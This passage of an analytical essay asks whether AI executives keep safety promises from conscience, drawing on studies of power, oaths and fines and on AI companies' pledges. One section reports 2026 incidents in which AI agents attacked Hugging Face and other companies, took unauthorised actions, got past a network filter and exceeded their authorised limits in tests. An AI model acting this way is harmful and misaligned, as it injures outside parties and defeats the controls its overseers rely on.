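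Selection contributed less than discipline, partly because some opportunists behaved well until they were re-elected and then stopped. This mimicry reduced the selection effect by about 30%, and without it the two effects would have been roughly equal. A board could make the same mistake as the voters by promoting an executive who behaves well only until she has the top job.

Evidence from governors is still an imperfect guide to AI companies. Rivals and journalists watch a governor closely, whereas a developer can keep its test results private. That weakens discipline and makes selection more important. The estimates also assume that every governor is one of two types, although real people probably fall somewhere between them.

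### How long does selection take?

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, studied the long-run effects of the power to replace officials. In their model, a voter looks at the incumbent's past results in each period and either keeps or replaces him. Whoever holds office then secretly works or shirks, and the result depends partly on chance. Good politicians always work. Opportunists like being in office but dislike effort, and the voter can tell the two types apart only by their results.

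The outcome depends on whether the threat of dismissal could ever make an opportunist work all the time. In the simplest version, each result is good or bad and matches his effort with probability p. Holding office is worth 1 to him per period, working costs him κ, and he values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. The threat can be strong enough only if

δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ))

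Suppose the burden of working is half of what the office is worth to an opportunist (κ = 0.5). If results match his effort 90% of the time, the threat can work as long as his δ is at least 0.59. If they match 70% of the time, he has to be much more patient, with a δ of at least 0.91. At 60%, the required δ is above 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

Where the threat of being voted out can work, opportunistic politicians may behave well from their first day. But Kartik and colleagues prove that the same conditions also allow a much worse outcome, in which voters keep removing politicians with good records because they expect them to start shirking. Turnover is then high, yet shirking continues. Which outcome a country gets depends on what voters and politicians expect of each other.

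When the threat of dismissal is too weak, some opportunists always shirk at first, but every equilibrium of the model still ends with a good politician in office permanently. Each opportunist eventually produces so many bad results that voters are nearly sure he is an opportunist and replace him. Each good politician has some chance of building a reputation so strong that voters never dismiss her, and voters keep trying new people until one does.

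This guarantee is a striking argument for selection because it holds where monitoring is poor, as it is at frontier developers. However, the proof assumes that replacing someone causes little loss and that good politicians never retire. OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff after dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. In an earlier model that Kartik and colleagues discuss, opportunists can shirk in every period and keep their jobs, because the loss from replacing them outweighs the chance of finding someone better. If good politicians retire, the search for one also has to start again.

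An even bigger problem for AI is that the guarantee covers only what happens eventually. Voters identify opportunists by living through their bad results. Kartik and colleagues show that when good politicians are rare and leaders are easy to replace, a newly installed opportunist almost certainly shirks. A country can recover from a few years of neglected roads, but it may not recover from one release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic. If a company goes through five opportunists before it finds a committed leader, and each has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%.

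### What vetting can do in advance

If it is too dangerous to learn a leader's values by watching her in power, the people who appoint her have to judge them beforehand. In an invented example, 70 of 100 candidates are committed and 30 are opportunists. Vetting passes 95% of the committed candidates and 60% of the opportunists, who are good at interviews.

| | Candidates | Pass vetting | Share of those who pass |
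|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 70 | 66.5 | 79% |
| Opportunists | 30 | 18 | 21% |

The vetting has raised the share of committed people from 70% to 79%. That gain would be worthwhile for a company hiring hundreds of managers, since most of them would be committed and colleagues could restrain the rest.

Vetting is much less reassuring when it is used to choose a handful of chief executives. If six developers each independently chose a leader from the candidates who passed, the chance of at least one being an opportunist would be 76%, compared with 88% without vetting. To reduce that chance to 10%, the vetting would have to pass only about 4% of opportunists instead of 60%, and an interview is unlikely to screen them out that well. Founders appoint themselves, so they don't go through even this much vetting.

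### Who wants the job?

The illustration also assumes that opportunists are no more eager than anyone else to apply. But *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated in a simple dice game were more likely to prefer government jobs. Hanna and Wang inferred cheating from improbably high scores. More than a third of the students scored in the top 1% of what chance would predict, according to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*.

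The effect was modest. In an earlier version of the research, described in The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Nurses with above-median dice scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that the game scores are related to conduct on the job. Wang told The Crimson that the results don't necessarily apply outside India. They may apply even less to AI companies, which attract people for many reasons, including worry about AI.

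If power strongly attracted opportunists, vetting would be harder. If only 40 of every 100 candidates were committed and the pass rates stayed the same, about 51% of those who passed would be committed.

Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the group's average propensity for corruption. They cautioned in their working paper that more explicit measures of corruption may have little predictive power. A board would probably learn little from asking a candidate for chief executive about her ethics, and she would soon recognise a dice game as a test. Her past decisions would be better evidence if the board could find out about them, especially those in which she gave something up and thought nobody would notice.

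### When students broke their own standards

Vetting people before they gain power fails if power then changes them, however accurate the vetting was. Comparing leaders with other people can't show whether power changes them, because corrupt people may have sought power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving power to randomly chosen business students at a Swiss university.

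In the first experiment, 162 leaders each decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers who had no say. A leader could keep the default division, share more equally, or selfishly take an extra 50 points at a total cost of 60 to the followers, which left the group poorer overall. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some leaders could also take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader made a selfish choice.

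| | Only the smaller selfish option | Both selfish options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment comes closer to testing a commitment, because the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should choose before appointing any leaders. Only 3.3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. The 168 leaders in the final analysis each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. A random 72 of them gained two more followers in the second stage and the larger selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

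Most leaders had rejected the selfish option when asked beforehand. Among these leaders, 81% of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those who didn't. Fifty-two percent of the powerful leaders chose it at least half the time, compared with 20% of the others.

Although nobody could punish the leaders, 47% of the less powerful ones kept to their standard and never took the selfish option. This is evidence for internal commitments, but only 19% of the powerful leaders did the same.

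Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality test made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power. Their study included only 168 leaders, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) stress that not everyone misuses power, and they also suspect that power has the most effect on people with high testosterone.

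Bendahan and colleagues think that power makes breaking a norm less painful, which would lower c, the weight of a person's own commitment in the inequality used earlier. But their design also increased the temptation by introducing a larger selfish option, which tripled the gain, g, from $1 to $3 a round. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, a change that could be due to chance. It then rose to 39% when the larger option was introduced. Someone whose values had not changed might give way once the reward tripled.

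The two explanations call for different remedies. If power weakens conscience, a company should limit how long anyone holds it. If larger temptations are to blame, shorter terms won't help much, and the company should limit what a leader can gain from a single decision. Bendahan and colleagues recommend limiting leaders' discretion, which makes sense under either explanation.

### What an oath adds

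Doctors and Dutch bankers swear oaths, and a board could ask an AI executive to do the same. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of that reported amount in tax. They could lie without consequence but knew the tax would go to the Red Cross, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*.

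The table shows the results for some of the oaths.

| Oath | Average share of income reported | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To be honest when reporting final income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| To be honest, understanding that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest, because "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| To be honest, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
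| To be honest, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths made people measurably more honest. The most effective oath named the exact act people might cheat on and reduced the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Appeals to honour and character did little. The ranking is uncertain, though, because no oath clearly beat a plain promise to give honest information after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers also predicted poorly which oaths would work best, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their predictions and the results.

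Oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income than at the start of the task. An AI executive's first-day promise to benefit humanity is therefore unpromising, because it is vague and perhaps years too early. It would be better for her to declare before each release that she has read the results of the loss-of-control tests and has withheld none of them from the board. That declaration could also be used as evidence against her in court, so if it worked, fear of a legal sanction might be part of the reason.

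Even after taking the most effective oath, 4.8% of participants reported no income at all, and a single executive who ignored her oath that completely could cause a disaster.

### From pocket money to real power

The stakes in the oath trial were tiny. The average participant owed about 24 pence in tax, and evasion totalled £737.96, or 14.2% of the tax due. Leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned more, about $59 each, but a single selfish choice gained them at most $3. An AI executive might gain a fortune, or a lasting lead over every rival, from a single early release.

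Executives do not necessarily behave worse than students, because guilt can grow along with the gain. Few people would feel very guilty about taking $1.20 from an anonymous classmate, but almost anyone would feel terrible about causing a pandemic. Someone who would take the money might still refuse absolutely to cause a pandemic.

But an executive rarely faces the choice in that form. She is more likely to weigh a certain and expensive delay against a small chance of harm to people she will never meet. In the first Swiss experiment, when only the smaller selfish option was available, leaders with three followers gained as much from it as leaders with one. The followers' total loss was also the same, but each of the three lost a third as much. The chance of a selfish choice was 61% for leaders with three followers and 39% for leaders with one. Having more followers may have affected the leaders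 in other ways, but if people do feel less guilt when harm is spread thinly, a risk shared by everyone on Earth could trouble them very little.

The experiments also did not capture effects that take years to develop, because their leaders were students of about 21 who held power briefly. A chief executive has time to get used to being obeyed and to surround herself with people who agree with her. She may also have spent years defending a principle in public and have colleagues who would be appalled if she dropped it, though in that case part of her restraint comes from other people.

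Finally, nearly all the students agreed on what a responsible leader should do, so the researchers could tell when one broke that standard. AI executives disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so one who drops a safety commitment may have sincerely changed her mind.

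## Have AI companies kept promises that nobody could enforce?

The Swiss students chose anonymously and faced no punishment, so conscience is the obvious explanation for those who held back. AI executives almost never decide under such clean conditions, but some of their decisions come closer than others. Three questions help to pick those out:

- Did keeping the promise cost the company something it wanted?
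- Could the company have broken the promise without outsiders noticing?
- Was the company free of pending threats, such as an investigation or the aftermath of a scandal?

In the inequality g < pL + c, a yes to the first question means g, the gain from a breach, was large. A yes to the other two means the expected penalty, pL, was small. If all three answers are yes, the leaders' own commitment, c, is about the only thing left that could have restrained them. If any answer is no, an opportunist might also have kept the promise, so outsiders learn little about whether the leaders were sincere.

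Few public cases can show that an AI company kept a promise out of conscience, because a company that announces its restraint may be seeking praise. When a company keeps a promise in secret, outsiders don't learn of it. The known cases therefore probably understate how often conscience leads companies to keep their promises.

### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting the models' weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Within a week of the July 2023 announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023) objected in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the commitments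 lacked timelines, audits and consequences for failure.

Because nobody could enforce these promises, they are a fairly good test of whether companies act on conscience. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point, and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

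The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, a year after OpenAI.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
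| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Giving one company, Palantir, full marks instead of no points would account for exactly that difference. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way.

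Companies that kept promises only when it suited them would produce much the same pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real authority, which could delay a product. The high score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 83.9%.

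But these scores measure disclosure. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof, though the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish evidence, and publishing details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. A point can also overstate what a company has done. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

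The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the companies that signed first had the least to change, and signing may have had little effect.

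Sixteen companies, including some from the earlier group, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They mainly promised to publish safety frameworks. In March 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such a framework, including Anthropic. On that count, at least four of the 16 still lacked one almost two years later. The promise was easy to keep, because publishing a framework takes little effort and a missing one is easy to notice.

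### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

The policy seems to have affected the company's conduct while the pledge was in force. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, part of the stricter safeguards the company activated in May 2025. No law required the filters, but Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, and anyone who tries to get past the filters can see their effects.

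Anthropic also narrowed the security part of those safeguards that same month. According to its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the standard would now exclude sophisticated insiders in general, not just a smaller group working for foreign states. The company argued that the dangers didn't call for protection against such people. That may be right, but a promise restrains a company less if the company can redefine it just as it starts to apply.

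The same log contains a more favourable example. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Outsiders would probably never have noticed these lapses. But the admission required little sacrifice, so it fails on the first question. Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

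In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Williams and Freund, it did not lower any protection already in place. It promised to keep those protections whatever its rivals did, and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But it moved stronger future measures, such as protecting weights from theft by foreign governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to take those measures if its rivals don't.

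Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly on the grounds that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops. The company's accompanying post adds that its tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments have acted slowly, and that a single company might find the later safeguards impossible to implement. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

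These arguments are serious, and the last describes a real defect in promises of this kind. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and fall behind, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge before it had to sacrifice much to keep it, so nobody will find out whether it would have made that sacrifice.

Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Earlier versions of its pledge to pause contained an escape clause, at first for extreme emergencies. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

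The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes Anthropic's honesty about a promise it wasn't going to keep. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but the new risk reports made them more favourable. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

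Anthropic's open announcement of the change is modest evidence of good faith. It could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose, and it accepted a lot of bad press instead. But a self-interested company with good legal advice might have done the same, because California had just made it illegal for large developers to break their own frameworks.

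OpenAI had also allowed for competition when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to the news site Semafor. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the flexibility of Anthropic's new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company's pledge to pause was supposed to bind it in roughly that way.

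In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it describes as non-binding, and it has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself. The work also improved a product it sells, so a company acting only in its own interest might have done it too.

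### Five decisions to hold back in 2026

A company can also restrain itself without having promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up valuable time in 2026.

| Made public | What the company did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
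| 31 August | Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks | In late July it had disclosed break-ins by its own models |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September, and California was investigating the company |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and California was still investigating |
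| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic said no incident had prompted the decision |

The first four decisions all fail on the third question. Each followed an embarrassing incident or came during an official investigation, and the September decisions did both. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's summer pause directly to two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Even an executive with no conscience would have wanted to prevent a second attack while customers and prosecutors were watching, though the leaders may well have been horrified by what their systems did.

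Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of these four decisions, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. It also comes closest to satisfying the second question, because outsiders had not seen the internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised, which suggests that the internal commitment of someone at the company, though not necessarily an executive, played a part. But California was demanding documents, so OpenAI could not count on keeping a bad test result secret. Customers also might not have wanted a model that exceeded its instructions.

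Anthropic's disclosure of its break-ins is better evidence of honesty than Google's. KTVU reports that Anthropic announced them nine days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, once staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs. Anthropic might have been able to stay silent for longer. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. However, Anthropic had just seen a rival's attack become public, and may have expected its own break-ins to come out too.

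### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November delay may be the best example of a company restraining itself without being threatened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the industry needs to slow down, though he rejects a complete stop. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after transferring dozens in earlier months.

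Through those transfers, Anthropic lost the work of people whom its rivals would gladly hire. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic had begun training a model, so the company could probably have started on time without anyone noticing. This case does better than most on the first two questions.

It does less well on the third. California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic too. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. None of this forced Anthropic to wait, but it gave the company a reason to look careful.

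Even the cost of the delay is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but if they liked the delay, it rewarded shareholders, including the founders. Amodei could hardly have been sure of that reaction in advance, though, and releasing the model late could still lose Anthropic customers next year.

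Anthropic's theory of how it influences rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", creates a similar difficulty. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, responsible conduct attracts scarce researchers, so an ambitious executive with no conscience would still have a reason to adopt it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't judge the sacrifice without knowing what the company expected to earn.

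Anthropic chose to delay this model nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, and no promise required it to. In April, after critics asked what the February policy allowed, the company had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Dropping the pledge was therefore a poor guide to its conduct in this case. But Anthropic also set the length of the delay and can end it when it likes, which would have been harder under the old pledge.

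### Why a sincere leader might break a promise

The February reversal and the November delay can both be sincere if the downside of restraint depends on what rivals do. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a powerful model, and only the first such model matters. The careful company's model would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the careless company's a 6% risk (both figures are invented).

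If both continue, the overall risk is 4%. If the careful company stops alone, its rival is certain to be first and the risk rises to 6%. If both slow down and add safeguards, the risk might fall to 1%. A leader who cares only about preventing a catastrophe would most want this outcome. But if her rival refuses to slow down, she would rather break a promise to stop than keep it.

She could reach that conclusion without any interest in money or fame. In that case, breaking her promise would show that she was committed to reducing the risk and had treated the promise as a means to that end. A six-week delay is easier to justify than an open-ended pause, because she may still have the lead when it ends.

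The calculation depends on assumptions that she is badly placed to judge. Suppose competition makes both companies hurry and doubles the risk of each model, to 4% and 12%. If she stays in the race, the overall risk is 8%. If she stops, her rival no longer has to hurry and the risk returns to 6%, so keeping the promise is safer. The argument for staying also requires her to believe that her own model is less dangerous than her rival's, which the head of almost any company would like to believe. An opportunist can make the same argument, and outsiders can't check the probabilities.

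A leader who breaks a promise only because of her rivals might still be distinguishable from an opportunist, who would prefer the rivals to stop while he continues. She should welcome a rule that binds all of them, herself included, and should let others verify that she follows it.

Anthropic has made some conditional promises of this kind. In its current policy, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it commits to delaying its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it also commits to delaying, if necessary, to match their safety. These conditions are sensible in principle, because Anthropic loses less by waiting if it has a lead or if its rivals are careful too. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met,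 and it will rarely have strong evidence about what happens inside a competitor.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and called for a way for the leading developers to slow or pause AI development together (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, employees of several AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

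Not everyone believes the companies mean it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think Anthropic's June appeal was "a genuine call to slow down". Williams and Freund had made a milder criticism in March, arguing that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

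Thezvi's complaint about broken promises also matters most here, because the 1% outcome in the example requires each company to believe that the other will slow down. A developer that has withdrawn one pledge, even for good reasons, will find it harder to persuade a rival to rely on the next. Outside verification could replace some of that trust, but nobody yet has a proven way to provide it across all the leading developers.

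Amodei's November proposals give a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do on its own. He wants lawmakers to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version.

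## Do penalties strengthen commitments or displace them?

If lawmakers made Anthropic's voluntary waiting period compulsory and set a fine for violating it, the fine would add an expected cost (pL) to whatever commitment the company's leaders already have (c). Under the inequality g < pL + c, the fine can only help if c stays the same. But a penalty, payment or control can weaken an internal motive, an effect economists call crowding out.

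Suppose an executive would gain 8 (g) by cutting the waiting period short, and her own commitment to waiting is worth 10 (c). She waits even without a penalty. The legislature then introduces a fine, which adds an expected loss of 3. But she starts to see the rule as something the company can pay to break, and c falls to 4. Her total restraint is now 7, less than the 8 she would gain, so she breaks the rule. The legislature would have to raise the expected loss above 4 to restore the compliance it had before the fine.

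A fine backfires in this way when it reduces c by more than it adds to pL. Small fines and rarely imposed ones are the most likely to backfire because they add so little to pL. If the fine is repealed, c may stay at 4, which would leave the executive with even less reason to wait than she had under the fine.

### How a law can strengthen a commitment

A law can also strengthen people's commitments. It can add some guilt of its own, as in the litter example, and people may learn from it what is right or dangerous. An executive who thought tests for loss of control were optional may take them more seriously once legislators have heard from experts and required them. If her c rises from 6 to 9, she will give up a gain of 8 even if nobody enforces the law.

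A law can also reassure a willing developer that its rivals must comply. Suppose 5 of the 8 units an executive gains by skipping a test come from not falling behind a rival who skips it. If she believes the law will make the rival run the test, her gain falls to 3, and a c of 4 is enough to restrain her.

This works only on executives who would prefer everyone to run the test. An executive who wants to get ahead gains more from cheating when the rule slows down every rival. The state therefore has to enforce the rule against developers run by such executives, or willing developers will stop believing that their rivals comply.

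### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The fine was worth about $2.70, or about what a babysitter earned in half an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres cancelled it without explanation.

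The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled in the centres with a fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine crowded out parents' sense that the teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse, and led them to see her time as a service they could buy.

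The other explanation, which doesn't involve conscience, is that the fine lowered the penalty parents expected. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could then infer from the fine that the worst they faced was a small charge. If so, c may not have changed.

If the second explanation is right, legislators should be careful about setting a low maximum penalty. An executive who reads in SB 53 that she risks at most $1 million per violation may worry less than she did when the law was vague. California's lawsuit against OpenAI reduces this problem because it shows that the state can also use older laws with larger penalties.

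Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would work. But a token sum may be worse than none. In a related experiment they report, people answered 50 questions from an IQ test, and those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were offered no payment per answer.

Later evidence on fines for lateness is more favourable to deterrence. In 2020, researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, along with a similar one about reporting income for tax. Respondents said they would break the rules less if there were a fine, and there was very little sign of crowding out. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but a French city that fined real parents also got a better result than Haifa. Several features of its policy made the fine harder to mistake for a price. The city had included parents in a working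 group on the problem, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort.

### When control feels like distrust

People can also resent being forced to do a minimum. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a two-player game. The agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum gift.

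Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Principals seem to have expected this, since most of them chose not to impose a minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's *Distrust* (2004), an early version of the research.

How much the principal gained or lost depended on how strict the minimum was. In an invented example, half the agents would freely give 30 and the other half nothing, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish agents give 10 but offends the generous ones, who now give only 15, so the average falls to 12.5. A minimum of 20 makes everyone give 20, more than the average in either other case.

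Other researchers have found smaller effects. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) failed to replicate the result for the medium minimum. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. It largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but they were usually too small to cancel its benefits. In another variant, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. An AI developer might similarly resent a rule less if its rivals had to follow it too.

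Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives can either weaken or strengthen moral motives, though strengthening seems to be less common. An incentive that weakens moral motives can still increase restraint overall. If a fine adds 6 units to an executive's restraint but removes 2 by weakening her conscience, her restraint still rises by 4, which is less than the fine's designers hoped.

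### Factories that promised to police themselves

Parents and students are very different from companies with lawyers and shareholders. The closest evidence on companies comes from American factories that promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) they would monitor themselves.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes the EPA's Audit Policy, under which a company that reports its own violation and commits to regulating itself can get a smaller fine. The discount applies only to the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the violation, and it is 75% if the company found the problem without a systematic programme of self-auditing. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify. The policy is only a guideline, so the EPA doesn't have to grant the discount.

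Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used this policy to study when companies keep such promises. They examined hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They tested whether a facility's compliance improved after it made a stated commitment by joining the policy, and whether this depended on its past record and how regulators had treated it.

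Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

Short and Toffel attribute the different effects of watching companies and threatening them to the companies' motives. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that self-regulation needs some motivation "to just do the right thing", and that coercion turns it into a game of cat and mouse. Facilities that promised under threat to regulate themselves failed to improve, but that doesn't mean they got worse, so the magazine's claim that threats decrease compliance is too strong.

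A simpler explanation for the finding about threats could be that threats change who makes promises. Suppose 20 of 100 factories are sincere. Without a threat, those 20 and 5 of the others promise to monitor themselves, but only the sincere ones do it, so 80% of the promises are kept. If the EPA then threatens all the factories, the 20 sincere ones and 60 of the others promise. Again only the sincere ones follow through, so the share falls to 25%, even though no factory has become less sincere.

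Regulators also don't choose at random which companies to threaten or inspect. They may threaten those they already suspect, perhaps for reasons that don't appear in the official record. Short and Toffel's results are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the results of Olken's random audits in Indonesia.

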